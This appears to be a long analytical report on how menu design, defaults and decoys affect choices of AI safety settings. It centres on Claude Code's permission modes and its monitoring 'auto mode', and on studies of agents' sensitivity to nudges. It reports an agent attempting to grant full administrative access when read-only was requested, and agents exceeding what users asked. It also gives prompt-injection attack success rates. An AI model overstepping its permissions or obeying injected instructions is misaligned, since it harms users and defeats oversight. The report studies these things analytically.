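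Data on coding agents' permission modes are the closest field evidence on how people use a real menu of safety settings. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which benefits commercially when people let its agents do more work. Anthropic has not published each mode's share before and after it changed the default.

### The six modes

A permission mode fixes which actions the agent may take without asking its user. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

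| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Reading files, plus commands that pass an automatic check | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic check | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
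| Don't ask | Reading files and using pre-approved tools, with no way to approve more | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to grant full administrative control instead, and the second model blocked it.

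Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that the modes differ mainly in who approves each action: the user, the second model, a list of rules or nobody. This makes them harder to rank than Google's filter thresholds. Manual mode lets the user approve any action, so its protection depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts.

Users can also write their own rules. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks it, even in bypass mode. In every mode, Claude Code asks before deleting critical folders, but users can turn off this prompt in bypass mode.

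### How the default changed

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview for its Team plan on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all users on July 10, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). In early July, Anthropic changed the strict mode's label from "default" to "Manual", according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. People may have taken the old label as a recommendation, so the new one could have led fewer people to use the strict mode even before the default itself changed.

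Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), some people who had set a different default saw a one-time offer to switch. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, as did developers who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider.

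The opt-in period lasted about six weeks. Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code shows that sessions through other providers began to start in auto mode on September 25. Sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code followed on every plan on September 28, unless someone had configured another mode. A command that analyzes people's recent sessions also began to recommend auto mode, with an estimate of how many prompts the mode could have handled for them.

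On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still listed auto as the starting mode for Claude Code.

### How users left the strict default

Even before auto mode existed, experienced Claude Code users were approving fewer actions by hand than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of this that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let about 20% of their sessions run without any manual approval, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions.

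Anthropic describes the increase as users steadily gaining trust in the agent. In a passage in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the company adds that some of the increase may come from users changing a manual default to suit their preferences. A strict default may suit beginners if people learn to trust the agent over time, but if they wanted more autonomy all along, it only delayed them.

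Individual users may also have changed less than the difference between new and experienced users suggests. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged more than four a day. These heavy users may have preferred fewer permission prompts from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening afterward can work well for mistakes the user can undo, but it helps little if the agent has already deleted a database.

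By mid-2026, Anthropic had more detailed figures. The table refers to shell commands, typed instructions that can run almost any program on a computer.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
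| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the two groups together make up either about 48% or about 24% of active users.

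Because of these rules, the number of people in Manual mode would overstate how many still had its protection. Someone who lets the agent run any Python program is still in Manual mode, but the agent can do almost anything without asking.

The 25% figure for bypass mode is a share of sessions, so people who use Claude Code heavily affect it more. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate.

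### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes much of this behavior to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 deserved rejection.

When the agent proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean they want a different approach.

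Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

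| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing was not random, people who approve quickly could be overrepresented in the later results because they get through more prompts.

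Developers might be more careful with their own code than the testers were with code they had no reason to care about. But even if developers were four times as likely as the testers to stop dangerous commands, they would still stop only about 54% of these commands.

The automatic check may do worse on less obvious dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

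Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and meant mainly for people who would otherwise skip permissions altogether. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for both groups. The change would have affected careful reviewers who had never set a mode because Manual was already the default. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

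Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This supports the tester study, but the users had chosen their own modes and may have been doing different work. The comparison also depends on which sessions were flagged. For example, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented nothing.

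### Which mode is the strictest?

If most users review prompts as the testers did, auto mode is both safer and less disruptive than Manual, even though Manual looks like the strictest of the main modes because it asks most often. Manual then has the structure of a decoy. It is worse than auto mode (the target) on both measures, while it is safer but more disruptive than bypass mode (the competitor).

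A user who judges safety by the number of prompts would not notice that auto mode is better than Manual, so Manual may not work as a decoy. For a user who reads every prompt carefully, Manual may be the safest mode, which makes auto mode a compromise between Manual and bypass.

### Whether the strict default held

In most experiments on defaults, people keep the default by doing nothing, so effort discourages switching. With Manual, the default here, effort encouraged switching, because users had to answer a prompt each time the agent tried to run a command. If each prompt took five seconds, 50 prompts would take more than four minutes, while switching modes takes a keyboard shortcut.

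How often users stayed in Manual is therefore a poor guide to whether they will stick with defaults that take no effort to keep, such as Google's Off setting for filters. Auto mode interrupts people less, so they should be more likely to stay in it than they were in Manual.

Some users kept using manual mode. New users still approved something by hand in about 80% of their sessions, and three quarters of interactive sessions in mid-2026 started in a mode other than bypass. The default may have contributed to both figures, but no comparable group started with a different default, so the figures do not show how much.

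The August 14 change of default could be a better test because it reached some customers before others. Anthropic could compare how auto mode's share changed on the Team and Enterprise plans between that date and September 28. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the release of a new model, would cancel out.

The comparison would not completely isolate the effect of the default. Auto mode uses extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and Anthropic stopped charging Team customers for these tokens on August 7 but Enterprise customers only on September 19. Any difference between the plans could therefore be partly due to price. Enterprise administrators could also make auto mode the default for their own organizations during this period.

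### Where auto mode's users came from

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the new mode a "middle path" between approving each action and skipping permissions. A middle option can draw users from either side, so its effect on safety depends on which setting they would otherwise have used.

Suppose 75 sessions run in Manual and 25 in bypass, each with one dangerous command. If users are as attentive as the paid testers, they will stop about 10 of the 100 commands. Moving 20 bypass sessions to auto mode raises the number stopped to about 28, while moving 20 Manual sessions raises it to about 25.

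If the 20 Manual sessions instead belong to careful reviewers who would have stopped 95% of dangerous commands, moving those sessions to auto mode would let about one more dangerous command through. Auto mode is most clearly an improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode or approve prompts without reading them.

Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permissions altogether. Since mid-May, the automatic check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic chose Gusto as a success story, so it may not be typical. Another customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which reflects the company's choice more than its employees' preferences.

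To look for a compromise effect, researchers would need the shares of Manual and bypass before and after auto mode arrived. They could then at least tell whether auto mode took share from the two in proportion to their original sizes. A high share for auto mode would not be evidence of the effect, even if Anthropic published it, and the same is true of the hypothetical ChatGPT plan with adverts.

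Auto mode may not have become the middle option. In March, Anthropic described manual approval as the middle choice between bypass mode and a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Users who counted the sandbox as an option already had manual approval as a compromise.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has comparable modes. Auto-review checks actions automatically, and Full Access corresponds to bypass mode. Anthropic's announcement of the new default compares how well these modes resist attacks but does not report how many people use each.

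Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the agent read material that contained malicious instructions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Product | With automatic review | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Automatic review reduced the risk in Codex by more than two thirds, but the product mattered more than the mode. Claude Code without approvals resisted these attacks better than Codex with automatic review. Someone who switches products and picks the equivalent mode may therefore get a very different level of protection. The figures are for versions from July 2026, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

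## Do professional deployers and AI agents choose the same way?

Professional training does not reliably protect people from menu effects, although later studies failed to reproduce the best-known result on doctors. AI agents that choose on people's behalf are usually easier to sway than people, especially when an option is preselected.

### Doctors offered an extra treatment

Doctors, like deployers, weigh benefits against harms on someone else's behalf. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, surveyed 287 family physicians in Ontario about a patient with osteoarthritis. Some physicians, chosen at random, decided whether to prescribe one new drug, and 72% did. The others could choose between two drugs, and only 53% prescribed either.

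This result violates regularity. The share of physicians who prescribed nothing new rose from 28% to 47%, although that option was on both menus. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so recommended neither.

The researchers found similar patterns among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who set priorities for surgery, and 41 members of Ontario's parliament, who considered closing a hospital. The Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* reports that legislators were more likely to keep every hospital open when they had two candidates for closure instead of one. Only 32% of the legislators surveyed replied, so that result is weak.

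If deployers behaved like these physicians, adding a second active filter level to a menu could lead more of them to leave the filters off, but the physician result has not replicated well. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, gave the osteoarthritis scenario to 190 physicians and found no difference in their choices between offering one drug and offering two.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect in a randomized trial with 402 American physicians. The trial updated the osteoarthritis scenario and added one about a patient with back pain who wanted more of the opioid oxycodone. In the new scenario, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. The table shows how often physicians chose a new drug.

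| Study and scenario | One new drug on the menu | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, osteoarthritis | 72% | 53% |
| Altinger and colleagues, osteoarthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Altinger and colleagues, back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |

The increase in the trial isn't necessarily a bias, since a doctor who dislikes one drug may accept another. In the back pain scenario, two alternatives together got 55% of choices, or about 28% each, slightly less than a single alternative got when it was the only one offered. Offering three or four alternatives made little further difference.

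In the trial, women made up 58% of the group that saw one alternative and 41% of the other group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce. The researchers excluded 49 responses after assigning the groups, which may have contributed to the gap. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the trial and Roswarski's study are good reasons not to assume that a longer menu makes professionals more likely to keep the status quo.

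These studies do not test the compromise or decoy effects, because the added drugs were neither extreme nor inferior. Research on hiring comes closer to testing the decoy effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) reviews experiments in which an inferior candidate influenced people's choice between two others. In one, the effect occurred even though participants watched videos of the candidates and had no numerical scores to compare.

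### How a deployer's choice differs

A deployer's choice of safety setting differs from most choices in these experiments in four ways. Colleagues may review it, the deployer may make it only once, someone may ask for a justification, and the choice applies to many users. The table shows how each feature might change the three menu effects. Apart from some experimental evidence on justification, the entries are inferences.

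| Feature of the choice | Pull to the middle | Decoy effect | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues review it | Stronger if they object to extremes | Weaker if they know the options well | Weaker, because someone asks about the setting |
| The deployer makes it once | Slightly stronger, for lack of experience | Slightly stronger, for the same reason | Stronger, because nobody returns to the menu |
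| The deployer has to justify it | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker, unless "the provider recommends it" is reason enough |
| It applies to many users | Weaker if the stakes lead to testing | Weaker if the stakes lead to testing | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because a deployer with millions of users has good reason to test the settings but sees few of the refusals or harmful answers that would reveal a poor default.

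The evidence on whether requiring a justification reduces bias is discouraging. Simonson's experiments found that it had mixed effects on the choice of middle options. Schwartz, Chapman and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making*, sum up their results as "going from bad to worse". Like Simonson, they interpret their results in terms of people's search for reasons. A deployer who has to write a memo may find it easier to write "it was the moderate option" or "it beat the other model on both scores" than to estimate the harm.

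*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. Accountability did not reduce this bias in doctors' judgments of risk, but the irrelevant numbers did not affect which treatments they chose. A menu could likewise distort a deployer's estimate of risk without changing the setting they select.

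How to measure a menu's effect also depends on how many users each deployer has. Suppose one of 100 deployers has half of all users, and the other 99 split the rest equally. If a new menu moves ten of the smaller deployers from Open to Balanced, it affects about 5% of users. If it moves the largest deployer and nine others, it affects about 55%. The percentage of deployers who switch can therefore be a poor guide to how much safety changes in practice.

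The most direct evidence on deployers would be the share who change a content filter or permission mode from its default. Providers should be able to count this because they operate the filters. Anthropic could also count the Enterprise customers that opted in to Claude Code's auto mode before it became their default. Its published usage figures cover individual users and sessions, so they do not show how often administrators change a setting for a whole organization.

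### AI agents and preselected options

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared how people and eight language models responded to several kinds of nudge. In the experiment, players chose one of several baskets of prizes. The contents were hidden, but players could spend points to reveal them one cell at a time. In some rounds, the game first offered one basket as the default, which the player could accept or decline.

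People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without this offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%. With the offer, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini reached about 100%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people at 89% to 91%.

Suggestions produced larger differences. When the game recommended a random basket at the start of a round, people took it 37% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku took it 99% of the time. Even the least compliant model took it 62% of the time.

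Following the default was often a good strategy, because the default was always the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o Mini earned an average of 143 points without the default and 180 with it, compared with 161 and 175 for people. The models' sensitivity was more of a problem when the cue was unhelpful. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that people followed a misleading highlight 57% of the time, while most models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

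Those figures are from a later version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), which covered 14 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. Its abstract reports that recent reasoning models can be about as sensitive to nudges as people are, but only in some configurations. Dolan adds that keeping an agent's sensitivity to that level could make it 30 to 100 times more expensive to run.

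#### Shopping agents

Two experiments from late 2026 used a website instead of a text game. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) had agents shop in a simulated grocery store that resembled one from an earlier experiment with people. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent chose between two products in each of six categories.

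Some agents saw a neutral page. Others saw a page that preselected one product or labeled it as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product the nudge favored, so the favored product would have received about half of the choices if the nudge had no effect.

In November 2026, the same research group published *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), a similar experiment on three decision models. A decision model gives each option on a list a probability without writing any text, which makes it faster and cheaper than a language model. The researchers ran 600 shopping trips with each model, for a total of 10,800 choices. The table shows how often agents in the two experiments chose the product that the page favored.

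| Agent | Preselected product | Product with the satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |

If agents keep a preselected product 92% of the time, they choose it only 8% of the time when its rival is preselected, so changing the default shifts its share by 84 percentage points. The average shift in published experiments on people is 27 points. The tasks were different, but Halimeh and colleagues also found their agents more responsive than the people in the original grocery experiment.

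Reasoning reduced the influence of the default and slightly increased the influence of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons more is less likely to accept a preselected option automatically, but gives more weight to information about other customers. The label gave the agent some information about quality, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

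The models behind these averages differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 84% without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it 100% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label more often with reasoning (99%) than without (91%), but the larger GPT-5.4 did not. A deployer therefore cannot infer how sensitive an agent is to menu design from whether it uses reasoning, or from results for a larger model in the same family.

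Kaltenpoth and colleagues compare decision models to fast, automatic thinking in people, which could explain why defaults influence the models so strongly. A simpler explanation may be that switching away from a default took an extra action. At each step, the software gave the model the page's text and a list of things it could click. If a product was already selected, the model could finish the task by moving to the next category.

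The grocery experiments also gave agents little reason to reject the default. The language models were told to choose the products they preferred, with no mention of price, health or taste. An agent choosing a content filter for a children's app might resist a permissive default if it were told who would use the app. The experiments do not show how strongly a default influences an agent that has an explicit requirement like this.

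These results cover fairly recent models, but not newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Models differ so much that it isn't safe to assume the newer ones are more or less sensitive.

### AI agents and added options

The evidence on decoys is older and less consistent. In 2024, Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. They told the models that the two skills were equally important. The decoy was a third candidate with two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care, less than the first candidate in both.

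Adding a decoy raised the target's share of all choices for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and five of the six with GPT-4, so both models violated regularity. The effect was larger on average for GPT-4, which also showed signs of a compromise effect. A warning that explained the decoy effect with an example did not reduce the effect overall. With GPT-4, the warning reduced the bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

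Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a job applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV. An outdated model in a provider's picker could influence an agent in the same way.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) also found decoy and compromise effects in several GPT models, even when the researchers asked them for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision. This is consistent with the British experiment in which a chatbot's advice made people more responsive to a decoy.

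Not every model behaves this way. *Instructed to Bias* tested models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. In Mistral, this training raised the decoy effect from 3 to 24 percentage points when the more expensive product was the target, but there was no effect in the expected direction when the cheaper one was. Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product more often when it was the target, but chose the expensive one less often when it was the target. This looks more like a general shift away from expensive products than a decoy effect.

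#### Similar options

Decision models may respond to a new option in another way. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the decision model Jev with almost 300,000 requests. In most of them, the model had to read a customer's short message and identify what the customer wanted. The researchers first gave it two labels, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and then added a third.

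Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels by more than random variation could explain. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which raised the odds of the correct answer by about 10%. The similarity hypothesis predicts this result, which is the opposite of a decoy effect.

When the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, and the two versions of the wrong answer split most of the rest. If Jev treated safety settings the same way, adding Off to a menu that already had Block none would hardly change the total share of agents that chose an unfiltered setting. But the model may behave differently with safety settings, because choosing a safety level involves a tradeoff, whereas identifying a customer's request has a correct answer.

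Longer lists caused larger distortions. With 255 options, the odds between the original two labels typically changed by a factor of more than two. Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the distortion by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

The order of options can matter too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points. Ratings had little influence on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano because these models responded strongly to the order of the products. Such an agent might choose the first safety level on the list, whatever its score.

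### When an agent reads a menu built for people

A menu that only slightly influences people could largely determine what some agents choose. Suppose changing the default from Open to Strict leads 10% of the people who read the menu to switch to Strict, but 84% of agents. If one deployer in five leaves the choice to an agent, Strict's share rises by about 25 percentage points, and agents account for two thirds of that increase. The 84% comes from choices between groceries, so the figure for safety settings could be much lower, particularly if deployers give their agents clear requirements.

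Agents could also make deployers' choices more alike. People who read the same menu have different priorities and notice different things, but a thousand deployers who delegate the choice to the same model with similar instructions may all end up with the same setting, even if it is a bad one. If the model's developer releases a version that responds differently to defaults, many of those deployers could get a different setting the next time they delegate, even though the menu has not changed.

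Some visual features of a menu should matter less to agents than to people. The decision models in the grocery experiment received the page as text, so they could not have distinguished a gray button from a brightly colored one. The text would still include words such as "recommended" or "most popular". A provider could therefore remove the visual emphasis from a menu and still steer agents through its labels.

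Effort probably also affects people and agents differently. An extra click deterred most of the people who would otherwise have rejected cookies, but agents do not get tired or bored. Agents still kept the default more often than people did, so removing effort does not by itself remove the default effect.

Some agents will never see a menu. If a coding agent builds a product on the Gemini API and sets no filter, the adjustable filters stay off, and the deployer may not know there was a choice.

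## When does a menu effect make a choice worse?

A menu effect makes a choice worse when it leads people to an option that suits them less or does more harm to others. This doesn't always happen, because someone who is unsure how much protection they need can learn from the range of options and the default. But these are reliable guides only if the provider designed the menu around its customers' needs.

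### Learning from the range

People often know how they compare with others better than they know what they need. A deployer may not know what "Block some" would do to their traffic, but be fairly sure that their product is about as risky as most. Wernerfelt (1995) argues in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* that such a person can rationally choose an option by its position on the menu.

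Suppose filter levels run from 1 (blocks least) to 5 (blocks most), and deployers' needs are spread evenly over the five levels. A provider that has studied those needs offers levels 1, 3 and 5, labeled Low, Medium and High. A deployer who knows only that their risk is about average picks Medium and gets level 3, which is right for them. Even a deployer with no idea of their own risk should pick Medium if blocking too much and blocking too little are equally bad, because Medium is off by 1.2 levels on average, while Low and High are each off by 2.

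Suppose the provider had offered only levels 1 and 3. A deployer of average risk who took that range as a guide would guess that they needed something halfway between, so they would have no reason to prefer either level. A hundred such deployers might split 50 to 50. Once the provider adds level 5, all 100 could sensibly choose level 3. Level 3's share would rise from 50% to 100%, which violates regularity, although nobody's needs have changed and nobody has made a mistake. Regularity holds for people with fixed tastes only if they learn nothing from the menu about which option suits them. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, shows that a compromise effect can arise this way in a market where customers behave rationally.

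Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, asked people where they thought the available products stood on a line from low price and quality to high, and used the answers to predict the effect that such learning alone would produce. Learning accounted for about two thirds of the average effect for the products they tested. Something else must explain the rest. Simonson and Tversky, for example, found a compromise effect even among people who had already seen the wider range of cameras.

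*Effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* reports three studies in which people chose the middle option more often when they lacked some product information. The effect weakened when they could put off the decision. These results fit both the view that people learn from the menu and Simonson's idea that people who cannot decide pick the option least open to criticism.

### When the range misleads

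The deployer's reasoning fails if the provider chose the range for another purpose. The table shows how the deployer of average risk, who needs level 3, fares on three menus with identical labels.

| Provider's aim | Low | Medium | High | Result of choosing Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match customers' needs | 1 | 3 | 5 | Right level |
| Save the cost of strict filtering | 1 | 2 | 3 | One step too permissive |
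| Avoid bad publicity | 3 | 4 | 5 | One step too strict |

The deployer cannot tell these menus apart. The right level is still available on the cost-saving menu, but it is labeled High, so a deployer of average risk has reason to avoid it.

Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008) found in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity* that people chose larger soft drinks when the researchers removed the smallest size or added a bigger one. They conclude that sellers do best by making both changes, which increases how much people drink.

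Kamenica's model also allows for manipulation. A firm may add an expensive product of needlessly high quality, which loses money by itself but increases demand for the firm's other products. An AI provider could similarly add an extremely strict level to increase demand for its other levels.

Uninformed customers may also do better with a shorter menu. Overcoming Bias' *Why we like middle options, small menus* quotes Kamenica's explanation that firms introduce the most popular varieties first. Someone who has to pick at random is therefore more likely to get a product that suits many people from a short list than from a long one.

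### Distrust of visible decoys

People also use the menu to judge the company that designed it. In seven experiments with 3,328 people, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024, *Social inferences from choice context*) found that an obvious decoy made participants trust the seller less.

In one experiment, 552 Americans imagined getting a letter from an internet provider. Some saw two plans, one cheaper and one faster. Others also saw a third plan that cost more than both. This third plan was either a decoy, slower than the faster original plan, or a sensible option, faster than both.

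| Menu | Average distrust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|
| Two plans | 4.46 |
| Two plans and a decoy | 6.22 |
| Two plans and a sensible third plan | 4.17 |

The sensible plan made no statistically significant difference, so neither the longer menu nor the higher price explains the distrust. Participants also listed their thoughts about the offer. Compared with people who saw two plans, those who saw the decoy were 34 percentage points more likely to think the company had made a mistake and 21 points more likely to think it was trying to fool customers.

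Because of this distrust, a decoy can lose a seller more sales than it brings in. In an experiment on binoculars with 402 people, the decoy raised the target's share from 72% to 84% when participants had to say which pair they would buy from that seller. But it raised the share who would rather look elsewhere from 74.5% to 83.0%. If those who stayed had the same preferences as everyone else, the decoy would reduce the target's sales from about 18 to about 14 per 100 shoppers.

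An innocent explanation for a decoy can prevent it from damaging trust. When the inferior internet plan was inferior only because a better one was temporarily discounted, people trusted the provider about as much as they did without a decoy. An AI provider that keeps an outdated model in its picker might therefore avoid suspicion by explaining that some customers' products still depend on it.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but Bogard and colleagues found a similar pattern in games with small amounts of real money. On average, players entrusted 5.4 of their 10 cents to a partner who had offered them a decoy and 6.1 to one who had not. The decoys were also easy to spot, but deployers who do not notice that Block none is better than Off have no reason to distrust Google for offering both.

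Bogard and colleagues argue that reacting to a decoy may be rational, because the decoy may be evidence about the seller. They leave open whether companies that offer decoys really are less trustworthy.

### Learning from the default

People can also learn from a default if they take it as a recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein found evidence in 2006 that they do, and *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* successfully replicated the finding with 602 Americans, who inferred policymakers' views from the defaults for organ donation and retirement plans. Participants also thought that not enrolling people by default was closer to having no default than enrolling them was. By analogy, deployers may take a filter that is on by default as advice to use one, but take a default of Off as a sign that the provider has no view.

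The value of a recommendation depends on whose interests it serves. *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which defaults were more informative when the person setting them and the person choosing had similar interests. People's willingness to accept a default depended on how similar those interests were and on how good their own information was. In a survey, many consumers thought that companies set defaults strategically.

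However, people in these experiments were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice, a difference that learning cannot explain. A deployer who knows that a provider has a commercial reason to turn its filters off may still give the default too much weight.

### When people have no prior preference

*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) points out that people often form their preferences while choosing. The case for learning from the menu assumes instead that they already have needs they would recognize if they knew more. A committed vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, but how they rank unfamiliar vegetarian dishes may depend on the time of day, the company or even the menu's font. Likewise, a developer who has never weighed harm against usefulness may have no prior preference for the menu to distort.

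This is a problem for the standard in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) considers the standard easy to apply when people already have a clear goal, as when a doctor's text messages remind a patient to take medicine. He thinks it also works for people with self-control problems, such as smokers who want to quit. A Claude Code user who means to read every permission prompt but keeps approving them unread has a similar problem, and might welcome a default that checks actions automatically.

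It is unclear how common self-control problems are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said yes when asked whether they had any issue of self-control. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that even a very minor issue would justify a yes. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as a button that locks gamblers out of their own accounts.

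The standard is inconclusive when the default itself creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, a woman whose default is a cheap, basic health plan prefers that plan. If her default were an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would prefer that one instead, so her approval doesn't show which default is better. Similarly, a provider that makes Strict the default and finds that most deployers are satisfied has learned little about which default is better, because they might have been just as satisfied with Open.

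Sunstein proposes either investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people select when they have to choose actively. For a safety menu, the second approach could mean showing deployers the drawbacks of each level with nothing preselected, then making their most common choice the default.

Sugden doubts that this would reveal a true preference. A patient who agrees to an operation after a doctor stresses the benefits may regret it after reading a website focused on the risks. If people's judgments depend on the context, we cannot use those judgments to determine which context is right. Informed deployers might similarly choose a stricter level after reading about harmful answers than after reading about refusals.

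Hausman proposes using rules of thumb about what is prudent for most people, such as saving for retirement, and making those rules easier to follow without coercion. For coding agents, one such rule might be to ask before deleting data that has no backup. A rule for a violence filter is harder to think of, because a news service and a children's game need different settings.

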